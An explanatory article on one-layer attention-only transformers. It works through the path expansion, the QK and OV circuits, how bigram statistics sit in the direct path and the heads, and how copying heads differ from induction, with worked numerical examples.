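# Copying in one-layer attention-only transformers and how it is told apart from bigram statistics and induction

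## What does a one-layer attention-only transformer compute?

A transformer is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to each possible continuation. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe it in *Speech and Language Processing* as the standard architecture for large language models. Full-size transformers stack many layers, each with attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

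A one-layer attention-only transformer has a single attention layer and no MLP layers. It is a poor language model, but researchers study it because they can analyze it so completely. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained such models at Anthropic and showed that the whole computation can be written as a short sum, with every term built from tables that relate tokens (units of text) to other tokens.

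Even a one-layer attention-only transformer can give a name a higher probability because the name has already appeared in the text. Several different mechanisms would produce this behaviour, but the layer's arithmetic allows only some of them.

### From tokens to a loss

The model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the 2021 models, the vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. A "one-hot" vector represents each token t as a list with one number per vocabulary entry, all zero except for a one in that token's place.

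Multiplying t by the embedding matrix W_E picks out one column of the matrix, a much shorter list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. This vector starts off the residual stream, the running total at each position to which the attention layer adds its results. At the end the unembedding matrix W_U turns the total into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

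p(token k) = exp(logit k) / sum of exp(logit m) over all tokens m

The output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, while adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against any other token by e, about 2.7.

Training adjusts the matrices to lower the cross-entropy loss, which at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Using the natural logarithm gives the loss in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats when the model gives the right token a probability of one half, and 10.8 nats when it spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 3.10 nats per token on held-out web text for GPT-2 Small, which has twelve full layers. That corresponds to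 a geometric mean probability of about 4.5% for the right token.

### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Let i be the position of the current token (the last one read, from which the model predicts the next), j the position of a source token (one the head attends to), and x the residual-stream vector at a position. Each head then does the following.

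1. It computes a query from the current token, q_i = W_Q x_i, and a key from every token up to and including the current one, k_j = W_K x_j.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by √d_head, where d_head is the length of these vectors. The result is one attention score per source position.
3. It applies a softmax to the scores, which gives attention weights A_ij that are positive and sum to one. Positions after i get a weight of zero, since otherwise the model could look at the token it has to predict.
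4. It computes a value for each source token, v_j = W_V x_j, and averages the values using the attention weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
5. It multiplies this average by W_O and adds the product to the residual stream at position i.

Suppose three source tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fourth token arrives with a score of 4, it takes about 83% of the attention, and the first token's share falls to 11% even though its score is still 2. The weight on a source token therefore depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. A head also cannot attend to nothing. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads sometimes attend to a default token when they find no match, and that the value vector there is small, so the head adds little.

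The LessWrong tutorial *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* points out that Elhage and colleagues leave the division by √d_head out of their formulas. The omission is harmless because W_Q can include this constant factor.

### The path expansion

Programmers usually implement a layer by stacking the averaged values of all heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into blocks, one per head, shows that the layer's output is just the sum of the separate heads' outputs. Leaving position aside for the moment, x_j is W_E t_j, and the residual stream after the layer is therefore:

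W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_O^h W_V^h W_E t_j

where h runs over the heads and j over the positions up to i. Write W_OV^h for the product W_O^h W_V^h. Multiplying everything by W_U gives the logits:

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

Elhage and colleagues call this the path expansion because each term corresponds to one path from an input token to the output. The first term is the direct path, which runs from the current token's embedding to the logits without passing through attention, so it depends only on the current token. Each remaining term corresponds to a path from a source token through one head, and is weighted by that head's attention to the source token.

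The matrix W_U W_OV^h W_E is the head's OV circuit (for "output" and "value"). It has one column for each possible source token, and the column lists how much full attention to that token would raise or lower every logit. The attention weights come from a second matrix, the QK circuit (for "query" and "key"). Substituting the embeddings into the dot product of query and key gives a score, before scaling, of

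t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK^h W_E) t_j, with W_QK^h = (W_Q^h)^T W_K^h

Each entry of the matrix in the brackets measures how strongly a given current token attends to a given source token.

| Matrix | Shape | Size in the typical 2021 model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding W_E | d_model × n_vocab | 768 × about 50,000 |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V (per head) | d_head × d_model | 64 × 768 |
| W_O (per head) | d_model × d_head | 768 × 64 |
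| W_QK, W_OV (per head) | d_model × d_model | 768 × 768 |
| Unembedding W_U | n_vocab × d_model | about 50,000 × 768 |
| Direct path W_U W_E | n_vocab × n_vocab | about 50,000 × 50,000 |
| QK circuit W_E^T W_QK W_E (per head) | n_vocab × n_vocab | about 50,000 × 50,000 |
| OV circuit W_U W_OV W_E (per head) | n_vocab × n_vocab | about 50,000 × 50,000 |

The last three rows are the useful ones because both sides of each matrix are tokens, so a person can look up an entry and say what it means. Each matrix has some 2.5 billion entries, but they are far from independent. Everything a head does passes through vectors of 64 numbers, so its QK and OV circuits have a rank of at most 64. The direct path has a rank of at most 768.

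Some transformers reuse the embedding matrix, transposed, as the unembedding, according to *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022). The direct path would then be W_E^T W_E, which is symmetric, so the logit for "Obama" after "Barack" would have to equal the logit for "Barack" after "Obama". A separate unembedding matrix W_U removes that restriction.

Later work has kept this decomposition. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) splits the logits of one-layer, one-head models into the same three parts, and *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) also treats the QK and OV circuits as maps from vocabulary to vocabulary. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) applies the two circuits to heads of a production model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a deep model, however, most heads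 read a residual stream that earlier layers have already added to, so token-to-token tables no longer capture everything a head responds to.

### What follows from the sum

All heads in the layer compute their queries, keys and values from the embeddings and add their outputs only afterwards, so no head can use another head's output. If one head collects information about the token before each position, that information goes only to the logits, and a second head cannot use it to determine where it attends. This is the main limit of a single layer, and it makes induction hard.

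The sum also separates the choice of source token from the effect of that choice. If two different current tokens give the same source token the same weight, the source token changes the logits identically for both. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights held fixed. The logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. An ordinary run is nonlinear because the weights also depend on the tokens. Each score is a product of two token vectors, the softmax is nonlinear in the scores, and the weights multiply values that also depend on the tokens.

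With fixed weights, the model is exactly linear except for layer normalisation, which most transformers apply to the input each layer takes from the residual stream and again before the unembedding. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. An analyst can fold all of these operations into the neighbouring matrices except the division, because the standard deviation depends on the vector.

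Normalisation complicates the analysis of a one-layer model only to a limited extent. The normalisation before the attention layer acts on bare embeddings, so one can apply it to every column of W_E in advance, as Elhage and colleagues do when they tabulate their one-layer models. The normalisation before the unembedding divides everything at a given position by the same number. This changes how peaked the prediction is, but not the relative contributions of the direct path and the heads.

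The layer normalization divisor matters for experiments that remove a head, because removing the head changes the divisor. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues compared each head's contribution to the correct token's logit, calculated with the divisor held fixed, with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output and recomputed the divisor. The two differed by 49% of the true effect on average. They then replaced each such divisor with a constant, one at a time, fine-tuning the model as they went, and the discrepancy fell to zero. Across four sizes of GPT-2, this raised the loss by 0.03 to 0.10 nats on a filtered set of mixed text. So language models can do nearly as well with constant divisors, but anyone who estimates a head's effect in an ordinary model by holding the divisor fixed should expect a sizeable error. The GPT-2 figure does not settle how large that error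 is in a one-layer model.

### Where position enters

Nothing in the equations so far depends on word order, apart from the rule that a head cannot look ahead. The original transformer, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), handled order by adding a vector for each position to the token embeddings at the input. Position then flows into everything, including the values and the direct path. *Shortformer* (2020) proposed adding the position vectors to the inputs of queries and keys only, and the models of Elhage and colleagues use a similar scheme. With p for the position vector, the score before scaling becomes

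(x_i + p_i)^T W_QK (x_j + p_j)

This multiplies out into four terms. One compares token with token and is the QK circuit as defined above, one compares position with position, and the other two compare a token with a position. The OV circuit and the direct path do not depend on position, so a source token's position can change how much attention it gets but not how that attention affects the logits.

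A head can use the position terms to attend to tokens at a fixed distance. The position vectors are made of sine waves, so shifting by one place rotates them, and W_QK can contain the matching rotation. Elhage and colleagues show a head in a one-layer model that attends almost entirely to the current token or the one before it.

Leaving the position terms out can make a QK circuit unreadable. The LessWrong tutorial describes a one-layer, one-head model trained to output the largest number in a list. The model added position vectors at the input, as in the original 2017 transformer. Its QK circuit showed no clear pattern when plotted from the token embeddings alone, but adding the right position vectors to the calculation revealed that larger numbers always drew more attention.

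Many current models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys so that the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens rather than their absolute positions. These also leave the values unchanged, but that is a design choice with exceptions. In *RoVE*, García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026) rotate the values as well, and they report that DeepSeek-V4 uses the same operation, introduced for other reasons. They also write out the path expansion for a one-layer model with rotated values. Each head in this model has a separate OV circuit for each distance instead of a single one, so the same source token can affect the logits differently depending on how far back it is.

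### The models of 2021

The example models of Elhage and colleagues have zero, one or two attention layers and no multilayer perceptrons. The typical model has 12 heads of dimension 64 and a residual stream of dimension 768; one exception has 32 heads of dimension 128. The models process up to 2,048 tokens, and every position can attend to all earlier ones. They add sine-wave position vectors only to the inputs of W_Q and W_K. The 12 heads of a typical layer have about 2.4 million weights in total, far fewer than the embedding matrix, which has about 38 million.

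When a text mentions Obama near the beginning, a one-layer attention-only transformer might give "Obama" a high probability after a later "Barack". If this prediction comes from bigram statistics, the weights store how often "Obama" follows "Barack" in the training text, and the earlier mention has no effect. If it comes from copying, a head attends from "Barack" to the earlier "Obama" and raises the logit of the token it attends to. Induction would require the earlier mention to be "Barack Obama" in full, because the model would find the previous occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

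## What are bigram statistics, and where does the model keep them?

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. The bigram statistics of a corpus give, for each token, how often every other token comes directly after it. Computing them takes only counting: go through the training text, tally each pair, and divide each tally by the total for the pair's first token. The result is p(b|a), the probability that b comes next when the current token is a. Take an imaginary corpus that contains "Barack" 1,000 times and "New" 2,000 times:

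| Current token | Next token | Count | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | Obama | 900 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Barack | Hussein | 60 | 0.06 | −2.81 |
| Barack | and | 40 | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| New | York | 1,400 | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| New | Zealand | 400 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| New | Year | 200 | 0.10 | −2.30 |

The last column uses natural logarithms, so it is on the same scale as the logits. A model with these values as its logits, and very low logits for every other token, would reproduce the probabilities. The calculation ignores everything before the current token, so the table still gives "Obama" 90% in a text about a man named Barack Jensen.

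### A model with no attention layer

Taking the attention layer out of a one-layer attention-only transformer leaves only the embedding and the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues call this a zero-layer transformer. Its logits are the direct path on its own, W_U W_E t_i. The model has no access to earlier tokens, so it must give the same distribution q(b|a) every time the current token is a. Its average loss over all those positions is

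−Σ_b p(b|a) ln q(b|a) = −Σ_b p(b|a) ln p(b|a) + Σ_b p(b|a) ln [p(b|a) / q(b|a)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the next token, which depends only on the corpus and not on the model's weights. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. A zero-layer model therefore cannot have a lower loss than the bigram table on its training text. In the imaginary corpus, its loss cannot fall below 0.39 nats after "Barack" or 0.80 nats after "New".

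The model reaches that minimum only when the entry of W_U W_E for next token b and current token a equals ln p(b|a), plus a constant that may depend on a. This is why Elhage and colleagues describe the best W_U W_E as an approximation of bigram log-likelihoods. Pairs that never occur in the corpus have a log-probability of minus infinity, which finite weights can only approach.

Gradient descent moves towards this solution early. In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues analysed a single trainable matrix between a fixed embedding and a fixed unembedding. The gradient for each pair of tokens is proportional to the predicted probability minus the true one, so training stops changing the matrix once the two agree. The problem is also convex, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum.

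Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, extended the analysis to attention-only transformers that learn from natural text. Tokens enter their model as one-hot vectors, so the output matrix is itself a vocabulary-by-vocabulary table and acts as the direct path. Early in training, its entry for current token a and next token b is approximately proportional to

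B(a, b) = p(a) p(b|a) − p(a)/|V|

where p(a) is the overall frequency of a and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The subtracted term is there because the untrained model gives every token a probability of 1/|V|. The factor p(a) has a practical consequence: the row for a token 100 times rarer grows 100 times more slowly, so a partly trained model should know the bigrams of common tokens best. The proof covers only the early steps, but Im and colleagues report that the trained weights still resemble their formulas later on.

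### Fitting the table through 768 dimensions

In the typical 2021 model, W_E and W_U together have about 77 million weights, or one for every 33 entries of a full bigram table. The direct path has limited rank, so it can only approximate the table.

*Birth of a Transformer* includes a construction that shows how a matrix can store such a table at all. Give every token a random embedding w_E and a random output vector w_U, and add up

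W = Σ_a Σ_b ln p(b|a) w_U(b) w_E(a)^T

Random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so multiplying W by w_E(a) and taking the dot product with w_U(b) gives roughly ln p(b|a), with some interference from the other stored pairs. Bietti and colleagues tested a trained matrix of this kind by measuring the KL divergence between its predictions and the true bigram distribution. Their vectors had 128 dimensions for a vocabulary of only 65 characters. There is much more interference with 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions. The direct path of an attention-only model also has no matrix in the middle, so the embeddings themselves have to be arranged to produce these values.

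Adding attention heads does not remove the limit, because everything passes through the same unembedding. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) restates the general result that a matrix of logits, with one row per input, has rank at most the width of the residual stream, however many inputs it includes. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that converting logits to log-probabilities can add one to the rank, because it subtracts the same number from every entry in a row.

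According to *Lost in Backpropagation*, two dimensions are enough to get the most likely next token and its probability right to any desired precision. If the output vectors of all tokens are placed around a circle, an embedding that points straight at one of them gives that token the highest logit, and lengthening the embedding raises that token's probability towards one. A narrow model can therefore easily store "Obama" after "Barack", but it cannot set the probabilities of all the other tokens independently, so its errors should show up mainly among the less likely continuations.

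It is less clear how much the limit matters in practice. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* measured the next-token distributions in a sample of natural text, then compared a transformer with the best approximation of the same rank. A low-rank approximation could fit the distributions well, but the transformer did not fit them as closely as its rank allowed. Whether the same holds for larger samples is an open question.

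The direct path is a poor place to look for a bigram table in models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that the shared matrix resembles the unembedding of a model with separate matrices more than its embedding, because gradients from the output side dominate early in training.

### Four effects with similar names

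People use "bigram" and "frequency" loosely for several effects. Consider a text that breaks off after its last word:

"Barack Jensen wrote to Maria. Maria was away, so Maria's sister answered Barack"

If each word is one token and "the" is the most common token in the training text, four ways of counting each give a different prediction.

| Effect | What it counts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Overall token frequency | every token in the training text | the |
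| Corpus bigrams | tokens after "Barack" in the training text | Obama |
| Token frequency in the present text | every token in these two sentences | Maria |
| In-context bigrams | tokens after "Barack" in these two sentences | Jensen |

The weights hold everything needed for "the" and "Obama", so a zero-layer model can make both predictions. Overall frequency is in fact part of the bigram table, since

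ln p(b|a) = ln p(b) + ln [p(b|a) / p(b)]

The first term is the same for every current token, and storing it takes a single dimension of the residual stream. The second term measures how much more or less likely b becomes after a.

Predicting "Maria" requires attention, because the model has to collect information from earlier positions, but the attention does not have to be very precise. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) notes that a layer which spreads its attention over nearly the whole sequence roughly averages the tokens in it. If the OV circuit then raises each token's logit in proportion to its share of that average, the most frequent token in the text gains the most.

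Predicting "Jensen" requires information about which token came directly after the earlier "Barack". *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) constructs a transformer that computes in-context bigram statistics with two attention layers of one head each. The first layer attends to the previous token, so each position also carries information about its predecessor. The second layer can then attend to the positions whose predecessor matches the current token. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports that trained models divide the computation in the same way, and that only the first attention layer attends appreciably to the previous position. When the current token has occurred just once before, counting in-context bigrams and induction give the same prediction.

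In ordinary text, these effects often favour the same token. An article on Barack Obama will contain "Obama" many times, often straight after "Barack", so three of the four counts favour "Obama" after the next "Barack". We therefore can't tell from a correct prediction there what caused it.

### Bigram information in the heads

It would be convenient if the direct path of a one-layer model held all the corpus bigrams and the heads held everything else. The path expansion rules this out, because a head can attend to the current token as well as to earlier ones. Separating that part of the sum gives

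logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h A^h_ii (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_i + terms from earlier tokens

The first two terms both start from the current token alone. If a head always put the same weight A_ii on the current token, its contribution would be a second bigram table added to the direct path's, and training would constrain only their sum. In practice A_ii varies, because the head divides its attention between the current token and earlier ones. The earlier tokens can therefore strengthen or weaken the head's table, but they cannot change which next tokens it favours. At the first position, every head must attend fully to the only token available, so the model's prediction depends only on that token.

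Elhage and colleagues describe the direct path as a kind of residual, which fills in the bigram statistics that other parts of the model do not supply. They found that it often covers pairs that no general grammatical rule would predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". The model may have learned a pair even if its entry in W_U W_E is low, because other parts of the model can supply that statistic.

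A head can also contribute bigram statistics by attending to a marker token that begins every text. The marker always changes the logits in the same proportions, but the size of the changes depends on the attention weight, which depends in part on the current token. The result is a very simple bigram table of rank one. This route probably matters less, since Elhage and colleagues found small value vectors at such default positions. Copying is also somewhat bigram-like, because the current token affects which earlier tokens a head copies.

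Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, give experimental evidence that attention weights can store corpus bigrams. They trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences in which a trigger token came before either a target that changed from sequence to sequence or a fixed "noise" token. The pair of trigger and noise token is a corpus bigram, like "to the" in English. In models with feed-forward layers (also called MLP layers), those layers learned the pair. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer from a model that had seen the noise token half the time, the model gave the correct target a probability of about 0.98. In models without feed-forward layers, the pair was stored in a single direction of the attention layer's value matrix.

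In this experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the embedding and unembedding fixed at random values, so the direct path could not learn anything and only the attention weights could learn the bigram statistics. A model with a trainable direct path may divide these statistics differently between that path and the attention weights.

In the analysis by Im and colleagues, which does not have this restriction, the heads also hold bigram statistics. Early in training, each value matrix is approximately the product of the bigram table and a table of which tokens tend to appear before which others, at any distance. Multiplying by the output matrix brings in the bigram table a second time. The resulting OV circuit raises the logits of tokens that can fill the same slots as the tokens that usually come somewhere after the source token.

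Deleting the direct path therefore does not delete all of a model's bigram knowledge. Suppose that after "Barack" the direct path favours "Obama" over some rival by 4 logits. A head also puts half its attention on "Barack", and its OV circuit favours "Obama" by 3 logits. Together they contribute 5.5 logits, or odds of about 245 to 1. Without the direct path, the head still contributes 1.5 logits, or odds of about 4.5 to 1, even if "Obama" appears nowhere in the text. An experimenter who expected the deletion to remove every bigram effect could easily mistake the remainder for copying.

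A single head has rank at most 64, so it can hold only a coarse bigram table, but several heads can divide the table among them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found heads attending to the previous token whose OV circuits use non-overlapping parts of the residual stream, so together they can carry more information than one head could. Heads that attend to the current token could in principle do the same.

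### Bigram subnetworks in larger models

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched fully trained GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to a billion parameters for the smallest set of weights that would reproduce the bigram table with all other weights set to zero. Their method, continuous sparsification, multiplies each weight by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. Training changes only these multipliers, to bring the model's output close to the bigram distribution while keeping as few weights as possible, and gradually forces each multiplier to 0 or 1. Chang and Bergen always kept the embedding, unembedding and layer normalisation.

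They measured success by surprisal, the negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next. In all eight models they tested, the best subnetwork's surprisals correlated with the bigram table's at r = 0.96 or higher. The full models correlated with the table at only 0.58 to 0.74, since they also use earlier context. About 10 million weights were enough to reach the plateau in every model, and far fewer came close. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings reached r = 0.959.

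The largest share of these weights was in the first MLP layer. In Pythia 1B, attention layers held 17.9% of the subnetwork, with 11.6% in value and output matrices and 6.3% in query and key matrices. Chang and Bergen suggest that the value and output weights may store bigram information, or may only be needed to keep the subnetwork compatible with the rest of the model.

The search is so flexible that it could find a bigram table almost anywhere. Even in a Pythia 1B with random weights it reached r = 0.896, and restoring the trained embedding and unembedding raised this to 0.986. The deletion experiments are better evidence that trained models depend on these weights. Removing the bigram subnetwork severely damaged language modelling and left models repeating a single frequent token, whereas removing a random set of weights of the same size and layout had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen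 do not claim that the full models make a bigram prediction internally and then refine it.

They also tested the direct path by removing everything between the embedding and the unembedding except layer normalisation. In a second test, they inserted a fitted linear map between the two.

| Model | Embedding and unembedding only | With a fitted linear map | Best bigram subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
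| Pythia 160M | 0.305 | 0.615 | 0.964 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.628 | 0.936 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 small (retrained) | 0.680 | 0.921 | 0.987 |

In these models, W_U W_E is not the bigram table. It may well be closer in a one-layer attention-only model, which has no MLP layer to represent bigram statistics instead. The second column of results may still be relevant to one-layer models, because in two of the three models tested, the embeddings needed little more than a linear map to reproduce the bigram table. Heads that attend to the current token supply such a map by changing W_U W_E into W_U (I + Σ_h A^h_ii W_OV^h) W_E, where I is the identity matrix.

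## How does one attention layer copy earlier tokens?

A head that attends only to the current token can only adjust the bigram table. By attending to earlier tokens, a head can add information about which tokens have already appeared in the text, which no bigram table contains. In the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, most heads used this information mainly for copying, raising a token's logit because that token had appeared earlier.

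### Two circuits, two jobs

The OV circuit of a copying head maps a source token to itself. When the head attends to "Obama", the logit of "Obama" goes up. In the vocabulary-by-vocabulary table, such a head has large positive entries on the diagonal, where the source and predicted tokens are the same.

This alone would make any token the head attended to more likely, whether or not it fit the context. The QK circuit restricts which tokens the head attends to. Elhage and colleagues found that heads attend back to tokens that could plausibly come next. When the current token is "Barack", an earlier "Obama" gets a high attention score and an earlier "the" gets a low one.

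Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) illustrates the two steps with the prompt "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". Training has given the QK circuit high scores for common names as source tokens when "Doctor" is the current token, so the head attends to "Smith". The OV circuit then raises the logit of "Smith". The first "Doctor" does not affect this, so the head would attend to "Smith" in the same way if the text had begun with "Mr Smith", apart from any effect of position.

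A short calculation shows why training produces this restriction. Take a head whose OV circuit is κ times the identity matrix, so that full attention to a token raises its own logit by κ. One step of gradient descent then changes the attention score of source token j in proportion to

A_j (u_j − Σ_k A_k u_k), with u_j = κ (1 − p_j) if token j comes next and −κ p_j if it does not

where p_j is the probability the model already gives to token j. The score rises when attending to j would have helped more than the head's average attention did. Over a whole corpus, the scores that grow are therefore those of pairs where the source token, having appeared once, follows the current token more often than the model expects.

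Elhage and colleagues call the resulting plausibility "bigram-ish", and the calculation suggests why it need not match the bigram table exactly. If the direct path already gives "Obama" 90% after "Barack", then p_j is high and copying can add little. After "Doctor", thousands of surnames are possible and the direct path cannot identify the one in this text, so copying an earlier "Smith" helps much more.

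Copying and bigram statistics therefore work together. The tokens available to copy come from the present text, while regularities in the training text determine where they can be copied to. The two also combine in the output, because adding to a token's logit multiplies its odds. Suppose the direct path gives "Smith" a probability of 0.05% after "Doctor" and the head adds 5 logits. The odds rise by a factor of about 148, and the probability rises to 6.9%. If the head added the same 5 logits to a token with a probability of one in 100 million, the probability would still be only about one in 670,000. The direct path thus keeps badly placed copies unlikely even when the QK circuit allows them.

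*Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, a set of notes on the 2021 work, describes copying as a refinement of bigram statistics. The head strengthens continuations of the current token that have already appeared in the text. If none have appeared, the model relies on the direct path. This can cause an error in the notes' invented example, "Seeing the dog panting, we all agreed it was a hot", where the next word should be "day". A copying head strengthens the prediction "dog" because "hot dog" is a common pair and "dog" has already appeared. Other heads or the direct path might still prevent the error.

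A one-layer model fails differently on a name that never occurred in training. According to Quanta Magazine, a model that can repeat "Smith" cannot repeat the made-up name "Gigamuru", because it has memorized no relationships between that word and others. This explanation is slightly imprecise, because a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, would normally break such a name into familiar pieces, and the OV circuit may well be able to copy each piece. But those pieces rarely follow "Doctor" in the training text, so the QK circuit has not learned to give them high scores.

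### A worked example with four tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the text is "C D A", so the current token is A. The direct path gives B a logit of 1 and the other tokens 0, as it would if B usually followed A in training. The layer's only head puts 0.8 of its attention on D and 0.1 each on C and A. Its OV circuit is three times the identity matrix.

The head adds 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the logit of D and 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to each of the logits of A and C. With the direct path included, the logits are A 0.3, B 1, C 0.3 and D 2.4. Their exponentials are 1.35, 2.72, 1.35 and 11.02, which add up to 16.44, so D gets a probability of 67% and B gets 16.5%. Without the head, B would get 47.5% and the other three tokens would get 17.5% each.

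The effect of replacing D with another token depends on the QK circuit, which sets the attention scores. D's attention weight of 0.8, against 0.1 for each of the others, means its score is higher than theirs by ln 8, or about 2.1. If the new token is B and it has the same high score as D, the head copies the token that the direct path already favours, and B's logit rises to 3.4.

Suppose instead that the new token is a second C, with the same low score as the first. Each of the three positions then receives a third of the attention. The two Cs add 2 to the logit of C, and the A adds 1 to the logit of A. The head still copies, but weakly and without much selection, because its attention weights must sum to one and this example has no default token to take up the attention.

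| Text | Attention | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C D A | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 8.2% | 16.5% | 8.2% | 67.0% |
| C B A | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 4.0% | 89.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| C C A | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 19.7% | 19.7% | 53.4% | 7.2% |
| any of these, head removed | none | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

All three texts end in A, so a bigram table gives them the same prediction, which is the last row. The head's contribution changes with the middle token. Induction cannot produce a prediction here because A has not occurred earlier in the text.

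A real head's OV circuit cannot be an identity matrix, because an identity matrix for 50,000 tokens has rank 50,000, while the OV circuit of a 64-dimensional head has rank at most 64. Every source token must therefore also raise the logits of some other tokens. If the head represented tokens as unit vectors pointing in random directions in 64 dimensions, the nearest of the 50,000 other tokens to any given token would have a dot product of roughly 0.5 with it, and would get about half its boost. Training can make these unintended boosts less harmful by placing related tokens close together. Elhage and colleagues observed that attending to a token also raises the logits of similar tokens, to a lesser extent.

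### What the 2021 models copied

Elhage and colleagues searched the expanded matrices of their one-layer models for large entries. For a chosen source token, they listed the current tokens with the largest QK entries and the predicted tokens with the largest OV entries. They chose source tokens that showed interesting behaviour, but also published the largest entries of several models without selection. Most heads used a very large fraction of their capacity for copying, and 10 of 12 heads in one model were significantly copying as measured by an eigenvalue count.

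*Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* gives an example in which "perfect" is the source token. The current tokens that attend most strongly to it in this head are "are", "looks", "is" and "provides", all words that "perfect" could follow. The OV circuit mostly raises the logit of "perfect" itself and, to a lesser extent, those of "super", "absolute" and "pure".

The same pattern turns up in computer markup, where copying requires no knowledge of what the symbols are for. In LaTeX, which is used to typeset mathematics, a backslash followed by "lambda" produces the Greek letter. Elhage and colleagues found a head in which a current token made of a dollar sign and a backslash attends to an earlier "lambda" and makes "lambda" more likely as the next token. The tokenizer separates the backslash from the letters after it, so a token that ends in a backslash has to be followed by the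 name of a command. In HTML, the language of web pages, an ampersand opens a code for a special character, and "nbsp" is the code for a space where the line may not break. After the token ">&", an earlier "nbsp" makes the model more likely to predict another.

Elhage and colleagues describe several forms of copying. In the table, A is the source token or part of it, B is the current token, and A′ is a token similar to A.

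| Pattern | What the head raises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A … B → A | the source token itself | "perfect" … "is" → "perfect" |
| A … B → A′ | a token similar to the source token | "perfect" … "is" → "pure" |
| BA … B → A | the remainder of the source token | " Ralph" … "R" → "alph" |

These lists of large entries are good evidence that the weights support copying, but only a rough guide to how strong any one case is. For a given current token, attention weights depend only on the differences between its scores, so a QK entry of 5 for "looks" may correspond to less attention than an entry of 3 for "is". Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that QK entries are not comparable between current tokens and that there is no obviously right way to normalize them. The ranking of "are", "looks", "is" and "provides" compares such entries, so it may not match the order of their attention weights. A low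 entry can also mislead, because a head may have no weight for a pair of tokens that another head already handles.

Research on larger models still defines copying by the two circuits. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) starts with the heads that most strongly push the prediction towards a name repeated in the prompt. It then checks whether each head attends from the last position to where that name appears, and whether its OV map raises the score of the name attended to. Head L5H9 has a copying score of 0.674 and attends substantially to the repeated name. The paper treats such measurements only as supporting evidence and bases its causal claim on interventions, such as replacing the name that a head reads.

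*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) uses the term "copy head" differently, for a head that attends to the position just before the current one, whichever token is there. This is a previous-token head, which moves information from each position to the next and need not raise the logit of the token it attends to.

### Words that the tokenizer splits

The " Ralph" case in the table comes closest to induction. It arises because tokenizers usually attach a space to the word that follows it. In the middle of a sentence, " Ralph" with its space is a single token. But sometimes a name has no space before it, for instance at the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark. This is rare, so the vocabulary often has no token for the name without the space, and the tokenizer splits "Ralph" into "R" and "alph".

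Suppose a story has mentioned " Ralph" several times, and a new paragraph opens with "R". Many names and ordinary words begin this way, so the direct path gives no single continuation a high probability. Elhage and colleagues found heads that partly specialize in this situation:

1. The QK circuit has a high entry for "R" as the current token and " Ralph" as the source token, so the head attends to " Ralph".
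2. The OV circuit's column for " Ralph" has a high entry for "alph", so the logit of "alph" goes up.
3. The model predicts "alph", which completes the name.

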